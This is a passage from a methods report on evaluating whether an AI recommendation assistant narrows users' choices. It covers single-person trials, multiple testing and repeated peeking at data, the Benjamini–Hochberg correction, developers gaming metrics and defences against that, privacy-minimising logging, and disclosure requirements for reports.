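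A trial on one person addresses the individual question directly, but may lack precision. *Individual-centric N-of-1 trials* (Piccininni, Wiehn and Konigorski, 2026) describes a trial in which a man recorded his mood three times a day for about three months, including a month without alcohol. On a scale from −2 to 2, his mood averaged 0.54 in the dry month and 0.47 the rest of the time. But the other months included more days off and social occasions. After accounting for these, the researchers estimated that abstaining raised his mood by 0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.15. So 264 entries weren't enough to distinguish a small benefit from no effect. Owen's dinners would yield far fewer scores in the same time, because he produces one dinner an evening and each diversity score takes weeks of dinners to calculate.

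Averages can also hide a harmed minority if other users' gains cancel out its losses, so the analyst should also compare the share of each group that had a large fall. Suppose 9% of the comparison group and 16% of the assistant's users lost two or more cuisines. If a trial assigned the groups at random, and chance differences are small, the assistant caused at least 7% of its users to lose that many. The true share could be higher, because the assistant may also have prevented large falls among other users.

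Comparing subgroups can help identify these people, but the analyst should choose the subgroups in advance, such as people who started with the widest range or people who delegate most of their choices. Differences between individuals are easy to over-interpret. In *MemUse*, memory made almost no difference to average satisfaction, and 11 of 29 users gave higher ratings with it. That doesn't show that memory suited those 11, because about half of users would lean each way by chance if it made no difference to anyone.

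### Testing many measures until one moves

This report has described more than a dozen measures, and most can be calculated with several time windows and category schemes. If an analyst tests 20 independent measures at the 5% level and the system affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The number of tests can grow quickly. The main table in Zhou and colleagues' study of film chatbots has 95, because it tests 19 terms, such as age and personality, for each of five outcomes. If none of the terms had an effect, about five tests would be significant by chance, and 13 were. Some of the 13 effects are probably real, but we can't tell which from the table. Findings such as that chatbots suit agreeable people better than conscientious ones therefore need to be tested again in a new study.

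Checking the data repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive, just as testing many measures does. Patra and Jha simulated studies in which researchers compared two identical groups, checked the data up to 100 times and stopped as soon as p fell below 0.05. This produced false positives in 37.6% of studies. A company with a live dashboard could easily check that often. Methods designed for continuous monitoring avoid the problem, and the one Patra and Jha tested produced false positives in 2.2% of studies.

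The simplest protection against false positives is to name one or two main measures beforehand and label everything else exploratory. If more are needed, the analyst can use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, as Akbulut and colleagues did for the outcomes they registered in advance. The analyst ranks the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank i at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × i/m. All results up to that rank count as findings. With 20 tests, a result that is the only finding must have a p-value of 0.0025 or lower.

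### When a measure becomes a target

A measure that works well in a study may stop working once a developer's bonus depends on it. Suppose an assistant suggests only Italian food. If the developer replaces one suggestion in five with a random choice from ten cuisines, the effective number of cuisines suggested rises from 1 to 2.4, although the assistant has learned nothing about what the user might enjoy. Matz and colleagues treat random choice as the theoretical upper limit on diversity.

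Overrides are just as easy to manufacture. If the assistant sets every recipe to five portions for a household of two, Marta will have to change the portions every evening. Her override rate will approach 100% and she will seem to be in control, even if she no longer thinks about which dish to cook. A developer could also raise self-initiated novelty by placing suggestions in the search results, where the log counts them as Marta's own discoveries.

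One defence against gaming a measure is to pair it with another that the same trick would worsen or leave unchanged. Random suggestions raise entropy but should also raise the share of dinners that people regret. Awkward defaults make people override the system more often but don't make them better at rejecting bad suggestions. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, reports both engagement and the diversity of consumption for each alternative algorithm. Engagement is a weak measure of benefit, but reporting both lets readers see whether an algorithm raised one while lowering the other.

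It also helps if an outside analyst chooses some of the measures and the developer learns what they are only afterwards. Interviews with a random sample of users can reveal tricks that nobody thought to measure.

### The privacy cost of logging a life

A log detailed enough to measure narrowing can reveal a great deal about someone. A year of Marta's dinners might indicate her religion, a pregnancy, an illness or a drop in income, as well as which evenings she had guests, who never agreed to take part. The company could also use the log to personalise more aggressively.

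The analyst should record only what the question requires. To find out whether Marta's range of cuisines narrowed, the analyst needs the cuisine of each dinner and who initiated it, but not the recipe, the time or the guest list. Her phone could do the counting and send only monthly totals. Recording one week in four would reduce the intrusion further but make the scores noisier. The log should stay separate from the profile and have a deletion date.

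Existing studies offer partial models. The man in Piccininni and colleagues' trial helped design his own log, which contained little more than his mood, his drinks and whether he had socialised. Matz and colleagues anonymised people's ChatGPT histories and removed the chatbot's replies, but sent the remaining messages to a language model to summarise. Akbulut and colleagues told participants after the study which chatbot they had used, and let them ask for their data to be permanently removed, which one person did.

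Collecting less data also limits later analysis. If the phone sends only counts of cuisines, nobody can check whether a different set of categories would change the result. The analyst should weigh that loss before collecting anything, but a minor concern about dinner choices may not justify a detailed log.

### What a report must disclose

Another analyst should be able to repeat the calculation and see where a different choice would have changed the verdict. This requires the following information:

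- The suspected harm, main measures, threshold and planned analysis, with the date when the analyst fixed them and any later changes.
- The rules for what counts as an action, a category, a novelty, a bad suggestion and a self-initiated action, along with the length of each window and the number of actions in it.
- The version of the system, how it used the profile, and any updates during the study.
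- The comparison condition, how people came to be in each group, and how many dropped out of each.
- Every outcome measured, including those that didn't change, with confidence intervals and the number of times anyone looked at the data.
- The distribution of individual changes, as well as the average.
- Who paid for the study, and whether the developer was rewarded for any of the measures.

Akbulut and colleagues' paper is a good example of how to report participant flow and changes to the plan. It reports that 1,381 people completed the first survey, 1,107 completed the first session, 999 completed all five sessions, and 992 were included in the analysis. The target was about 1,140. Dropout didn't differ significantly between the three groups. The paper also explains why the researchers replaced one planned analysis.

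A report of a trial on one person needs further details. *N-of-1 trials* summarises a reporting standard that covers the planned number and length of periods, any gap between them to let earlier effects fade, and how the researchers ordered the periods. The report should also explain how the analysis handled effects that carried over from one period to the next, and how reliable the measurements were.

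Publishing the raw log would often expose the people in it. The analyst can instead publish the code with an invented log in the same format, so others can check the calculation. An independent auditor can run the same code on the real log without taking a copy.
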